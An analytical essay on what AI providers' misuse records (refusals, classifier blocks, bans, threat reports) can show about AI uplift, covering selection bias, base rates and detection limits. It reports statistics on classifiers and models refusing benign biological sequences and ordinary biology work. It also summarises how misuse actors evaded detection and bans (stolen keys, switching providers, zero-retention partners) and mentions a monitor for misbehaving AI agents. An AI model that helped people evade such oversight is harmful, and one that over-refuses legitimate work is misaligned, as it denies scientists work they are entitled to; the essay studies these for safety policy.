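# What blocked and failed misuse attempts can tell us about AI uplift

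## What counts as uplift, and what records of misuse exist

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep records of the people who misuse them. The models refuse some requests, and automated filters block others. Staff also close accounts and occasionally publish descriptions of operations they have broken up. Policymakers and researchers search these records for evidence of uplift, the difference between what an actor achieves with an AI model and what that actor would have achieved without it.

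A case from October 2025 shows the difficulty. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of a hacking group already known to security firms. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American think tanks and critics of the Chinese Communist Party, which matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the operators used ChatGPT to debug malware and write phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening a malicious file or giving up a password) in Chinese, English and Japanese. OpenAI judged that they mainly sought "incremental efficiency" and that its model introduced no "novel offensive capabilities".

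OpenAI had the group's prompts and ChatGPT's answers. An analyst who knows the field can compare those answers with published hacking techniques, so the judgement about novelty is fairly solid for whatever passed through ChatGPT. Efficiency is harder to judge, because that requires knowing how fast the group would have worked without ChatGPT, and OpenAI never watched these people write a phishing email unaided. OpenAI also couldn't see what they did off its platform. The operators had looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if they did, which model they used.

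### The missing half of the subtraction

Written out, the definition is a subtraction:

U = outcome with the model − outcome without the model

U compares what the same actor, with the same goal, would achieve over the same period with and without the model. A provider's log records at most part of the outcome with the model and none of the outcome without it, because the unaided attempt never took place. Suppose a log shows a group drafting 100 phishing emails in a week. The log would be the same whether the group would have written 90 by hand, making U 10, or 5, making U 95.

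In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide performance with AI by performance without it, which gives ratios of 1.1 and 20 for the two versions of the example. This ratio also requires a measure of performance without AI. They point out that reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers from a model, rarely measure what the testers could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

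U also depends on which outcome is measured, and it can be negative. Volexity, one of the security firms tracking the group in OpenAI's case, observed its campaign from the targets' side. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports Volexity's finding that the group sent up to 26 phishing emails within three days, some of them mixing English, Mandarin and German in a single message. AI probably helped the group send more emails, but it may have reduced the number of recipients fooled per email. Volexity said it lacked the data to judge whether the group's use of AI had been a success.

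"Without the model" is also ambiguous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world with only the technology of about 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. For the phishing group, the pre-AI baseline is writing emails by hand. The post-AI baseline may well be using DeepSeek, in which case ChatGPT could add almost nothing. Developers do not use one baseline consistently, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also criticizes. If each company compares its new model with the last one on the market, every release can look harmless even as the total risk grows.

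Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while Britain's AI safety institute uses the term for gains by bad actors on harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Two statements that a model gave "no uplift" may therefore mean different things.

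Companies use estimates of uplift to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that sets a critical threshold at "material uplift" for a non-expert seeking a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and notes that the company never defines how much uplift is material. Public risk estimates also depend on uplift, so a wrong guess about what would have happened without AI makes those estimates wrong too.

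### New capability, access gain and efficiency gain

A single figure for U would still not show what kind of help the actor got. The most serious kind is new capability, meaning uplift that lets an actor do something few or no people could do before. In biology, the feared example is a model that helps someone create an entirely new pathogen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of misuse of the company's Claude models, raises that concern, though none of its five biological cases describes such a pathogen. In cybersecurity, the equivalent would be a kind of attack defenders had never seen, and Anthropic says that no operation in its report depended on one. The closest case is that of a Chinese-speaking group, labelled GTG-10007, that had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock and found several previously unknown ones. Skilled human teams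 also find unknown flaws, so this would count as new capability only if no human team could match the pace. Anthropic gives no human pace for comparison.

Access gain is uplift that lets a less skilled or poorer actor do what only skilled or well-funded actors could do before. Anthropic's clearest cyber example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets in Europe, and breached at least 14. The company says campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but readers have to take on trust this estimate of what the work would require without AI. A biological access gain would be an untrained person completing laboratory work that normally takes training. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) bases the measure on the type of actor that is of concern. For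 a low-skill loner who wants to cause a public disturbance, finishing the procedure with limited, inferior reagents and no new equipment might be enough.

AI provides an efficiency gain when an actor who already knows how to do something uses it to work faster, more cheaply or against more targets. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, used Claude this way. In one breach of a software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic also describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company judged Claude's help to be "primarily clerical assistance" in data analysis and study design, and it does not assert that the scientists in its biological cases meant harm.

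The ShinyHunters case scores zero for new capability, because stealing credentials and then data is an established technique, but high for efficiency. AI can increase harm even when it adds no new capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos, 2025) splits the effect of AI on cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm follows. The product of these four factors is a rough measure of expected harm. If AI triples the frequency of attacks and changes nothing else, expected harm triples, even though analysts see no new techniques.

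A finding of zero uplift can also miss access gain. In another case from *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI found no evidence that Russian-speaking malware developers had gained capabilities they could not have obtained from public resources. That comparison is sensible for a competent developer, but it settles much less for an amateur, who may be unable to use a technique that has been public for years. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose has the opposite fault. It goes to infinity for anyone who could do nothing alone, and they call this a "novel-capability flag" even where trained people have long been able to do the task.

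Experiments can estimate what people would achieve without AI by withholding the model from a comparison group, and they can measure each form of uplift separately. In the easiest attack exercise in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, but that result was not statistically significant.

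### From intention to published report

Real misuse has no comparison group, and its records are partial and scattered among different people. One of Anthropic's biological cases covers nearly the whole route.

A misuse attempt begins with an intention, which exists in someone's head, in private conversation or in an internal document, where no provider sees it. Investigators infer the intention later, as OpenAI did from the language and targets of the phishing group it investigated.

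Next the actor chooses a tool. Someone who decides against AI, or who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer, leaves no record with any AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes others who combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different points in an operation, so each company sees only part of it.

The request is the first thing a provider can record. In Anthropic's case, someone asked Claude in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform also used a service with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store the content of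 conversations, so a request may leave almost nothing to read afterwards.

The request then gets an answer or a refusal, which both the user and the provider can see. In this case, an automated classifier blocked the request. Such a block usually leaves a label for the policy area, such as "bio" or "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A less capable Claude model may still answer the same request.

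A flag is an internal mark, not visible to outsiders, that a conversation may break the rules. For both consumer and organisation accounts, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven. When an organisation's user deletes an unflagged conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. Records of misuse that the detectors missed can therefore disappear well before records of misuse that they caught.

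An investigation produces a much more detailed record, because analysts link accounts, read conversations in context and bring in outside information. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya requests, and Anthropic could have stopped there. It looked further because the application named a military research institute as the site of the work, and it found the platform and its customers only after doing so. Anthropic keeps the record private, apart from what it passes to authorities and other AI developers.

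The account holder can see the ban that follows, and the public can see it only as part of a total. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, for breaches of several policies, including the rule on supported regions. A ban may not stop the person behind the account. The chikungunya platform's operator returned within days, and later sent sensitive biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. Moving to another model, another provider or a method without AI is called displacement.

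Outsiders can't read about a case in any detail until the company publishes it, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. This choice adds to the selection effects that detection has already produced.

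Evidence of real-world results is mostly held by victims, police, security firms and social media platforms, not the AI provider. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation (a covert campaign to sway opinion) once the operation goes live. Cyberattacks are a partial exception. When Claude itself runs commands inside a victim's network, the provider can see the theft happen, which is how Anthropic could count the hacktivist's 14 intrusions. Such records show what an attacker achieved with the model far better than a draft email does, but they don't show what the attacker would have achieved without it. In the chikungunya project, Anthropic later saw research outputs that Claude had helped edit, and inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

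### Five kinds of evidence

The route leaves five kinds of evidence that outsiders cite when they argue about uplift. A provider's enforcement data includes refusals, classifier blocks, bans, flags and investigation files.

| Evidence | What produces it | Who can see it | What it can establish by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model itself declines | User and provider | One request to one model failed |
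| Classifier block | A separate automated filter stops a request or an answer | User and provider | A request resembled a restricted topic |
| Ban | The provider closes an account | Account holder and provider; the public sees totals | The provider found a breach of some policy |
| Threat report | The provider writes up cases it has chosen | Everyone | How one detected actor used the model, as the provider's investigators understood it |
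| Failed attack | An actor tries and falls short of the goal | Victim, security firm or provider, depending on where the attempt broke down | The actor did not succeed that time |

A model's refusals are easy to confuse with classifier blocks. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, explains that the two are distinct but that customers receive both under the same stop reason, "refusal". A count based on that label alone therefore combines the model's decisions with the classifiers'. It also includes harmless technical work, because the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 were deliberately conservative at launch.

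Failed attacks differ from the rest because the provider may have had no part in the failure. A Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The same group stole other companies' access keys and took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. Whether such a group counts as a failure depends on which of its goals the record describes.

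## Who gets caught: selection effects and survivorship bias

A provider can record only the misuse it notices, and the people it notices may differ from those it misses. If the two groups gain different amounts from AI, the average gain among the people it notices will not match the average among all malicious users. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely to be recorded than others. The standard example is the bullet holes in Second World War bombers.

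### Wald's bombers

In the popular story, the American military planned to add armour where returning bombers had the most holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, advised putting it where holes were rare, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* checks this against the surviving documents and finds "a solid germ of truth" but very little evidence for the best parts. Wald's memoranda are dry and technical, and contain no advice to the military. But his colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed the core of the story, writing that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald devised methods to account for the planes that never returned.

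*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of memoranda from around 1943, gives a hypothetical example in which 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Nobody can inspect the 41 that did not return. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 41, and that each hit is equally likely to down a plane regardless of how many it has already taken.

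Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit. A plane survives two hits with probability q². So if 7.2% of all planes came home with two hits, the share that received two hits must have been 0.072/q². The same reasoning applies to planes with one, three or four hits. Added together, these shares must equal 40%, the share of planes that were hit at all, since every undamaged plane came home:

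0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.400

The solution is q = 0.85, so an average hit brings a plane down 15% of the time.

Wald then assumes that the engines, which make up 26.9% of the plane's surface, receive 26.9% of all hits. But they have only 19.3% of the holes on the returning planes. He multiplies q by the ratio of these two shares, 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, and gets a 0.61 chance of surviving a hit to the engines, so such a hit downs the plane 39% of the time. The fuselage has the most holes, 38.6% of them on 34.6% of the surface, but a hit there downs the plane only 5% of the time, which makes it one of the safest places to be hit.

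This calculation requires knowing how many planes set out and where hits landed on all of them, including those that went down. The returning planes can't provide either fact. Wald shows why the second is necessary. If every hole on the returning planes is in one area, the enemy may never hit the rest of the plane, or every plane hit elsewhere may crash. The returning planes would look the same either way. Wald proposed working out the spread of hits from what was known about the enemy's guns, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed.

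### The missing cases are the ones that got away

Wald's problem is an example of survivorship bias, a selection effect in which people see only the cases that passed some filter and forget the rest. Wald could examine the planes that returned but not the ones the enemy shot down. Threat reports have the opposite gap, because an AI provider has data on the operations it stopped but not on those that got through.

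In Wald's example, the damage common on returning bombers was damage that a bomber could survive. Similarly, a habit that is common among banned users may be one that gets people banned. If most of the groups in a threat report write clumsy phishing emails and ask for help with basic malware, it may be because most attackers are unskilled, or because the skilled ones haven't been caught. We can't tell which from the cases alone.

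The bomber comparison is imperfect. An operation that a provider catches has not necessarily failed, since the hacktivist in Anthropic's report had breached at least 14 organisations. People who escape notice have not necessarily succeeded either, because many presumably get nowhere and give up. Attackers, unlike bombers, can also adapt to avoid detection. OpenAI describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, or perhaps deleted them by hand, after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of AI writing. Such adaptation can lower the detection rate (the share of real misuse that a provider finds) even if the number of scammers stays the same.

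The biggest difference is that providers lack both of Wald's outside facts. They don't know how many malicious users there are, or what mix of skills and aims those users had before any were caught.

### Six filters

Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of malicious users AI materially helps. A filter that removes people from the record makes this share look smaller if those people gain more from AI than the ones who remain, and larger if they gain less. The entries marked "down" below assume that skilled actors gain more than unskilled ones, which may be false.

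| Filter | Who tends to drop out | Effect on the apparent share helped |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of provider or open-weight model | People able to run their own model, and people for whom a hosted model isn't worth the risk | Down for the first group, up for the second |
| Visible intent | People whose requests look ordinary | Down |
| Skill at concealment | Skilled and well-funded actors | Down |
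| Limits on data retention | Organised users on private channels, and brief users | Probably down |
| Investigators' priorities | Anyone outside the expected categories | Either way |
| Choice of cases to publish | Routine and fruitless misuse | Up |

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) called OpenAI's reports "a brief window" because he expected threat actors to be running their own models within a year of June 2025. That was too pessimistic as a general rule, since Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using AI at every stage of its operations in 2026, with Claude among its tools. But cases like this can't show how many other groups have switched to running their own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, cautions that Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts has the same limit,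 because more sophisticated actors may deliberately choose other providers or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three conditions under which attackers would probably leave hosted models, which run on a company's own servers. Open models might become about as cost-effective, safeguards might become too restrictive, or attackers might find that they don't need the best models. These conditions would affect the provider's record of misuse differently. If skilled attackers leave because open models are good enough, the provider loses sight of people who gain a lot from AI. If attackers leave because AI of any kind adds little to their work, those who find it most useful remain, and the record overstates how much AI helps attackers in general.

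It can be unclear even who is using which model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had silently passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. A fraudulent reseller did the opposite, selling access to "Claude" while sending customers' requests to a different model.

Detectors and investigators can more easily recognise a request when its purpose is stated openly. In biology, Anthropic says, overt malicious intent is often a sign that an actor is "not all that sophisticated", since such people do dangerous things in plain sight. The same probably holds in other fields. One actor in Anthropic's report used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers, and the individual requests for quotes and suppliers looked mundane. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI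 personas that chatted with at least 25,000 people on fake dating apps within two weeks. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception. OpenAI likewise places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone of translation, code changes and website building. Its investigators look for patterns of behaviour across many requests, which reduces the bias towards catching actors with visible intent but doesn't remove it.

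Some actors hide their identity as well as their intent. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Anthropic still caught this person, as well as a member of the ShinyHunters network who had left a server address and several passwords exposed. Catching a careful actor shows that such actors can be caught, but not how many escape. Any skill that helps people avoid detection will be underrepresented in the known cases.

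Retention limits make organised users especially hard to detect, because zero data retention is a service that businesses use. After Anthropic banned the operators of the platform behind the chikungunya requests, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that had zero data retention. Short records also make slow projects hard to recognise, because an investigator may see only the latest month of work that began a year ago. Very brief use is easy to miss too, because it leaves far less evidence than weeks of conversation. One reseller's customer drafted a complete grant application with Claude in about an hour. Since an efficiency gain often consists of finishing sooner, the people who gain most in this way may leave the least evidence.

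What investigators find also depends on where they look. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That kind of search would never find an amateur working alone. The choice of target can raise or lower the share of cases in which AI appears to have helped. A team that pursues capable state groups will see more expert use of AI than one that pursues romance scams.

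The last filter is publication, and the best measurements of it come from conventional cybersecurity. *A tale of two cybers* (2020) examined 629 reports that commercial security firms published between 2009 and 2018. Only 82 (13%) discussed threats to civil society groups, and 22 made such threats their main subject. Evidence about one Russian group, APT28, suggests that these numbers are not low simply because hackers rarely target activists and charities. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of its phishing campaigns, compared with 24% for governments. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. A researcher at one firm explained that a case needs "something unique" to get into a public report. Reports from independent research centres document cases that the commercial reports leave out, though the study acknowledges that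 these centres have biases of their own.

Security firms use such reports to advertise protection. AI companies sell the tool that the attacker used, so a dramatic case may advertise a model's power or embarrass the company that made it, and commercial motives could push in either direction. The bias from Anthropic's stated rule of choosing its most notable and novel cases is easier to predict, and should favour large uplift. This makes a negative finding somewhat stronger, because if a company's most striking cases contain no new capability, the other cases it caught probably contain none either. The same inference can't be made about people the company never caught.

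### A thousand malicious users

An invented example shows how large these distortions can be. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a model. Of these, 900 are unskilled and 100 are skilled. The model materially helps 5% of the unskilled users and 40% of the skilled ones. The provider catches half of the unskilled users but only 5% of the skilled ones. If help has no effect of its own on the chance of detection, the expected numbers are:

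| | Unskilled | Skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Materially helped | 45 | 40 | 85 (8.5%) |
| Caught | 450 | 5 | 455 |
| Caught and helped | 22.5 | 2 | 24.5 (5.4% of those caught) |
| Missed and helped | 22.5 | 38 | 60.5 (11.1% of those missed) |

The true share of users who received material help is 8.5%. An analyst with the provider's complete enforcement data would find 5.4%, because skilled users make up 10% of the population but only about 1% of those caught. Users the provider misses are about twice as likely to have received material help as those it catches.

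Now suppose the provider publishes its ten most striking cases. It has about 24 helped users to choose from, so all ten can be people whom the model materially helped, and the published share is then 100%. Publication has raised a share that detection had lowered, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel out, because the size of the second depends on how many cases the provider publishes. If it published 40 cases by the same rule, the share would be about 61%.

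A provider that knew its detection rates could correct the enforcement data much as Wald corrected his. It would divide 450 by 0.5 to recover the 900 unskilled users, and 5 by 0.05 to recover the 100 skilled ones. But the second estimate would be very imprecise. If the provider happened to catch three skilled users, it would infer 60, and if it caught eight, it would infer 160.

The example also depends on skilled users gaining more from the model, but in the easiest exercise of RAND's trial, novices gained more than technically trained participants. If the rates are swapped, so that the model helps 40% of unskilled users and 5% of skilled ones, it helps 36.5% of all users and 39.6% of those caught. The cases caught would then slightly overstate uplift. Anyone who claims that enforcement data must understate uplift is therefore assuming something about who benefits from AI.

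### When help changes the chance of detection

So far, a user's chance of escaping notice has depended on skill alone. It may also depend on whether the model helped. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study this with a measure that they call misuse uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Misuse uplift is the difference between two success rates on a set of harmful tasks, T. The first, r_attack, is the share of tasks an attacker completes using a strong model with safeguards. The second, r_weak, is the share a weak model without safeguards completes when simply asked. If the attacker completes 50% of the tasks and the weak model 20%, misuse uplift is 30 percentage points.

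This formula estimates the result without the strong model by testing a weak one, but the answer depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Brown and colleagues argue that internet searches and unguarded open models are enough for most existing safety tests, so a strong model could add little on them. They therefore built a harder set. From 4,800 candidate questions they kept 50 in biology, along with some in cybersecurity, and dropped any that the weak models could usually answer. This makes r_weak low by design. The resulting Δ is a fair measure of what a strong model adds on tasks that weak models can't do, but not of the average uplift across everything that malicious users attempt.

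They also found that misuse which gains uplift can be harder to detect than overt requests for harmful help. In the example of 1,000 users, if the provider catches helped users only half as often as others of the same skill, the share helped among those caught falls from 5.4% to 2.8%, while the true figure stays at 8.5%. Misuse that gains uplift can also be easier to detect. For example, an AI agent that runs commands inside victims' networks for weeks leaves much more evidence than someone who asks a few questions. If the provider catches helped users twice as often as others, the share rises to 10.2%, above the true figure.

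### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists have faced this problem since the nineteenth century, and they call the crimes missing from official records the "dark figure". The reference article *Statistics* describes filters much like those in AI misuse: police learn of only some crimes and make arrests in only some of those cases, and prosecutors don't pursue everyone arrested. Sanchez and McLean write that victims stay silent for many reasons, including fear of retaliation and distrust of the police, and that some may not know a crime occurred.

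Victim surveys were the main remedy. Interviewers ask a sample of the public about crimes they have suffered, whether or not anyone told the police. The United States established a national survey of this kind in 1973, and Biderman, Dodge and colleagues explain that it distinguishes crimes that victims reported from those they didn't. The sample comes from the whole population, so police attention doesn't affect who is in it. Researchers get a better estimate of the total and learn which crimes the police are likely to miss. The corrections can be large. LibreTexts' *Dark or Hidden Figure of Crime* cites official figures showing that more than half of violent crimes in the United States, nearly 3.4 million a year, went unreported from 2006 to 2010.

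A survey of fraud or hacking victims could uncover some AI misuse that no provider had noticed, although victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them. It would also reach the many victims who never go to the police. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

Other kinds of misuse have no victim to survey. Haverkamp (2020) notes that victim surveys leave out "victimless" offences, which come to light through police monitoring and whose pursuit depends on police resources and priorities. This category includes people who use a model to plan an attack they never carry out and people in the early stages of work on a weapon. In these cases the provider's own monitoring may be the only source, and its selection effects remain uncorrected. A survey could therefore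 improve estimates for common crimes such as fraud while adding almost nothing on rare and catastrophic ones.

### How the companies answer

AI companies concede much of this criticism. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it is "only one part of the world of AI" and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that cover more of it. Comparing reports does sometimes help connect cases. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI linked it to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before.

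Anthropic presents its biological cases as evidence that state-linked researchers use its models for work with possible military applications, and it explicitly does not treat them as evidence that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent. This distinction is sound because one well-documented case proves that something happens, however the company selected it. Selection bias becomes a problem when readers infer from the reported cases that such misuse is common, or from the absence of a case that a type of misuse doesn't happen.

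*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the analyst firm Forrester, defends the reports on other grounds. It argues that critics shouldn't hold AI companies to the standards of the top security vendors, and that each published report pressures other providers to disclose misuse too. That is a good reason to want more reports, but it doesn't make the published cases representative.

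*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* objects that companies share findings only when it suits them, and proposes that governments set up an exchange to combine data from model providers, cloud platforms and others. An exchange would help most with operations spread across several companies. It would help less with selective publication unless members had to submit their dull cases as well as their striking ones, and it couldn't reveal an operation that every member had missed.

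## Base rates: reading counts when the total is unknown

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). That is more than a fifth of all accounts if Claude had 50 million in that period, but only about 1% if it had a billion. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts alongside the number of bans, so readers can't tell which is closer. They lack the base rate, which is how common misuse is in the whole population before anyone looks at a particular case.

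### What the companies publish

Anthropic has the longest public series of ban totals:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
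| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

These totals have no breakdown by type of harm. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned 2.14 million accounts in 2025 alone, so the cyber cases described in detail are a tiny part of the total. The rest could involve spam, fraud, users in unsupported countries or almost anything else the company's rules forbid.

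The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. One Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report ran several ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single account belonging to someone linked to Chinese law enforcement. That user's status reports described influence work by at least hundreds of staff using thousands of fake social media accounts. A count of banned ChatGPT accounts would give the developer more weight than the state operation.

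OpenAI publishes less about bans. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such reports and 794 government requests for user data, but no total for accounts banned over cyber or biological misuse. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the same months. OpenAI's figure is more than eight times as high, which could reflect more users, more uploaded images, better detection or worse behaviour.

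European law requires companies to publish some further counts. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its figures may not be comparable between services or periods. OpenAI may count several actions against one piece of content, and it records warnings to users under "suspension". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025.

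Ratios can also mislead when the total is unknown. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. That is encouraging if OpenAI recognises nearly all the scams. But if the estimate counts only recognised scams, and OpenAI recognises one in three, the two uses are about equally common.

### A hundred malicious users among a hundred million

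Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are seriously malicious. An excellent automated filter flags 95% of the malicious users and 0.1% of everyone else. Investigators then review each flagged account, keeping 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious users | Other users | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
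| Flagged by the filter | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by the second review | 85.5 | about 100 | 46% |

Fewer than 1 in 1,000 flags from the filter are true. Even after the second review, slightly more than half of the remaining accounts belong to innocent people. The general formula is:

share of flags that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the base rate, s is the share of malicious users the filter flags, and f is the share of other users it flags by mistake. When p is one in a million, even a very small f produces far more false flags than true ones.

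The 46% also assumes that the second review's errors are independent of the filter's. That may be optimistic, because a virologist whose ordinary work triggers a biology filter may look suspicious to a human reviewer for the same reason. If the review kept 5% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 5,000 innocent users would remain, and less than 2% of the remaining users would be malicious.

A strict second review can also throw away true cases. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses a two-stage monitor that Anthropic runs on its internal AI agents. The second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. That monitor looks for misbehaving AI, so its error rates may not carry over to human misuse. If they did, and the review kept half of the true flags in the example, about 48 of the 588 remaining accounts (8%)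 would belong to malicious users.

Measured error rates for refusals are much higher than the 0.1% in the example, at least on difficult material. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested three Claude models on biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, only about 1% of Opus 4.8's refusals would concern toxins. Most ordinary traffic is unrelated to biology, so the share of all users wrongly stopped would be much lower than these rates. But many of the false flags would come from people who work with such sequences every day.

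For anyone reading published totals, a more important consequence of the example is that misuse can grow greatly while the total rises only slightly. If the number of malicious users grows from 100 to 10,000, the filter flags 9,500 of them, but false flags stay at about 100,000. The total therefore rises by only 9%, although serious misuse has grown a hundredfold.

A change to the filter can have a much bigger effect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company retrained the model's launch classifier, which had blocked almost all biology queries. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The number of blocked requests would therefore have fallen sharply in August 2026 even if interest in bioweapons had stayed the same.

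### Why counts rise

Bans can rise because a service has more users, because the provider detects more of the misuse already there, or because a larger share of users misuse the model. If a provider has 10 million users, 10,000 of whom misuse its model, and it catches 20% of those, it bans 2,000 accounts. If the number of users, the detection rate, or the share of users who misuse the model doubles, it bans 4,000, so the published total alone can't show which of the three changed.

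Mistaken bans and repeat offenders also make ban counts harder to interpret. A person who is banned, opens five new accounts and loses each one adds six bans to the count.

Anthropic's ban counts show how little we can infer about misuse from such changes. Bans fell by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but that is not enough to conclude that misuse fell by a third. In August 2025 the page listed only breaches of the Usage Policy as grounds for bans, but by January 2026 it also listed breaches of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported regions. This broader list may have contributed to the doubling of bans in late 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the eightfold jump that followed, because the wording stayed the same.

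The appeals are partial evidence of what caused that jump. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each half of the year to June 2026, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic had probably begun to ban people on weaker evidence or by cruder rules, although its reviewers may have become more lenient. But mistakes can't explain most of the increase. Even if 10.6% of all bans were wrong, the same as the share of appeals that succeeded, more than 10 million correct bans would remain.

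Three more numbers would make it much easier to tell the explanations apart. The first is the number of active accounts, which would show how much of the rise came from growth. The second is the rate of misuse found by an old version of the detector, which a provider could keep and run on random samples of conversations from both periods to hold detection constant. If that rate is the same in both, the extra bans probably come from better detection or stricter rules, unless malicious users have learned to avoid the old detector. Tests with planted accounts, described below, could check for such avoidance by measuring the third number, the detection rate in each period.

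A breakdown by detection method would help as well. Of Anthropic's child-safety reports for early 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. Without the classifier, the company would have made 13% fewer reports, even though its users were the same. It could publish a similar breakdown for bans.

### What "no evidence of new capability" is worth

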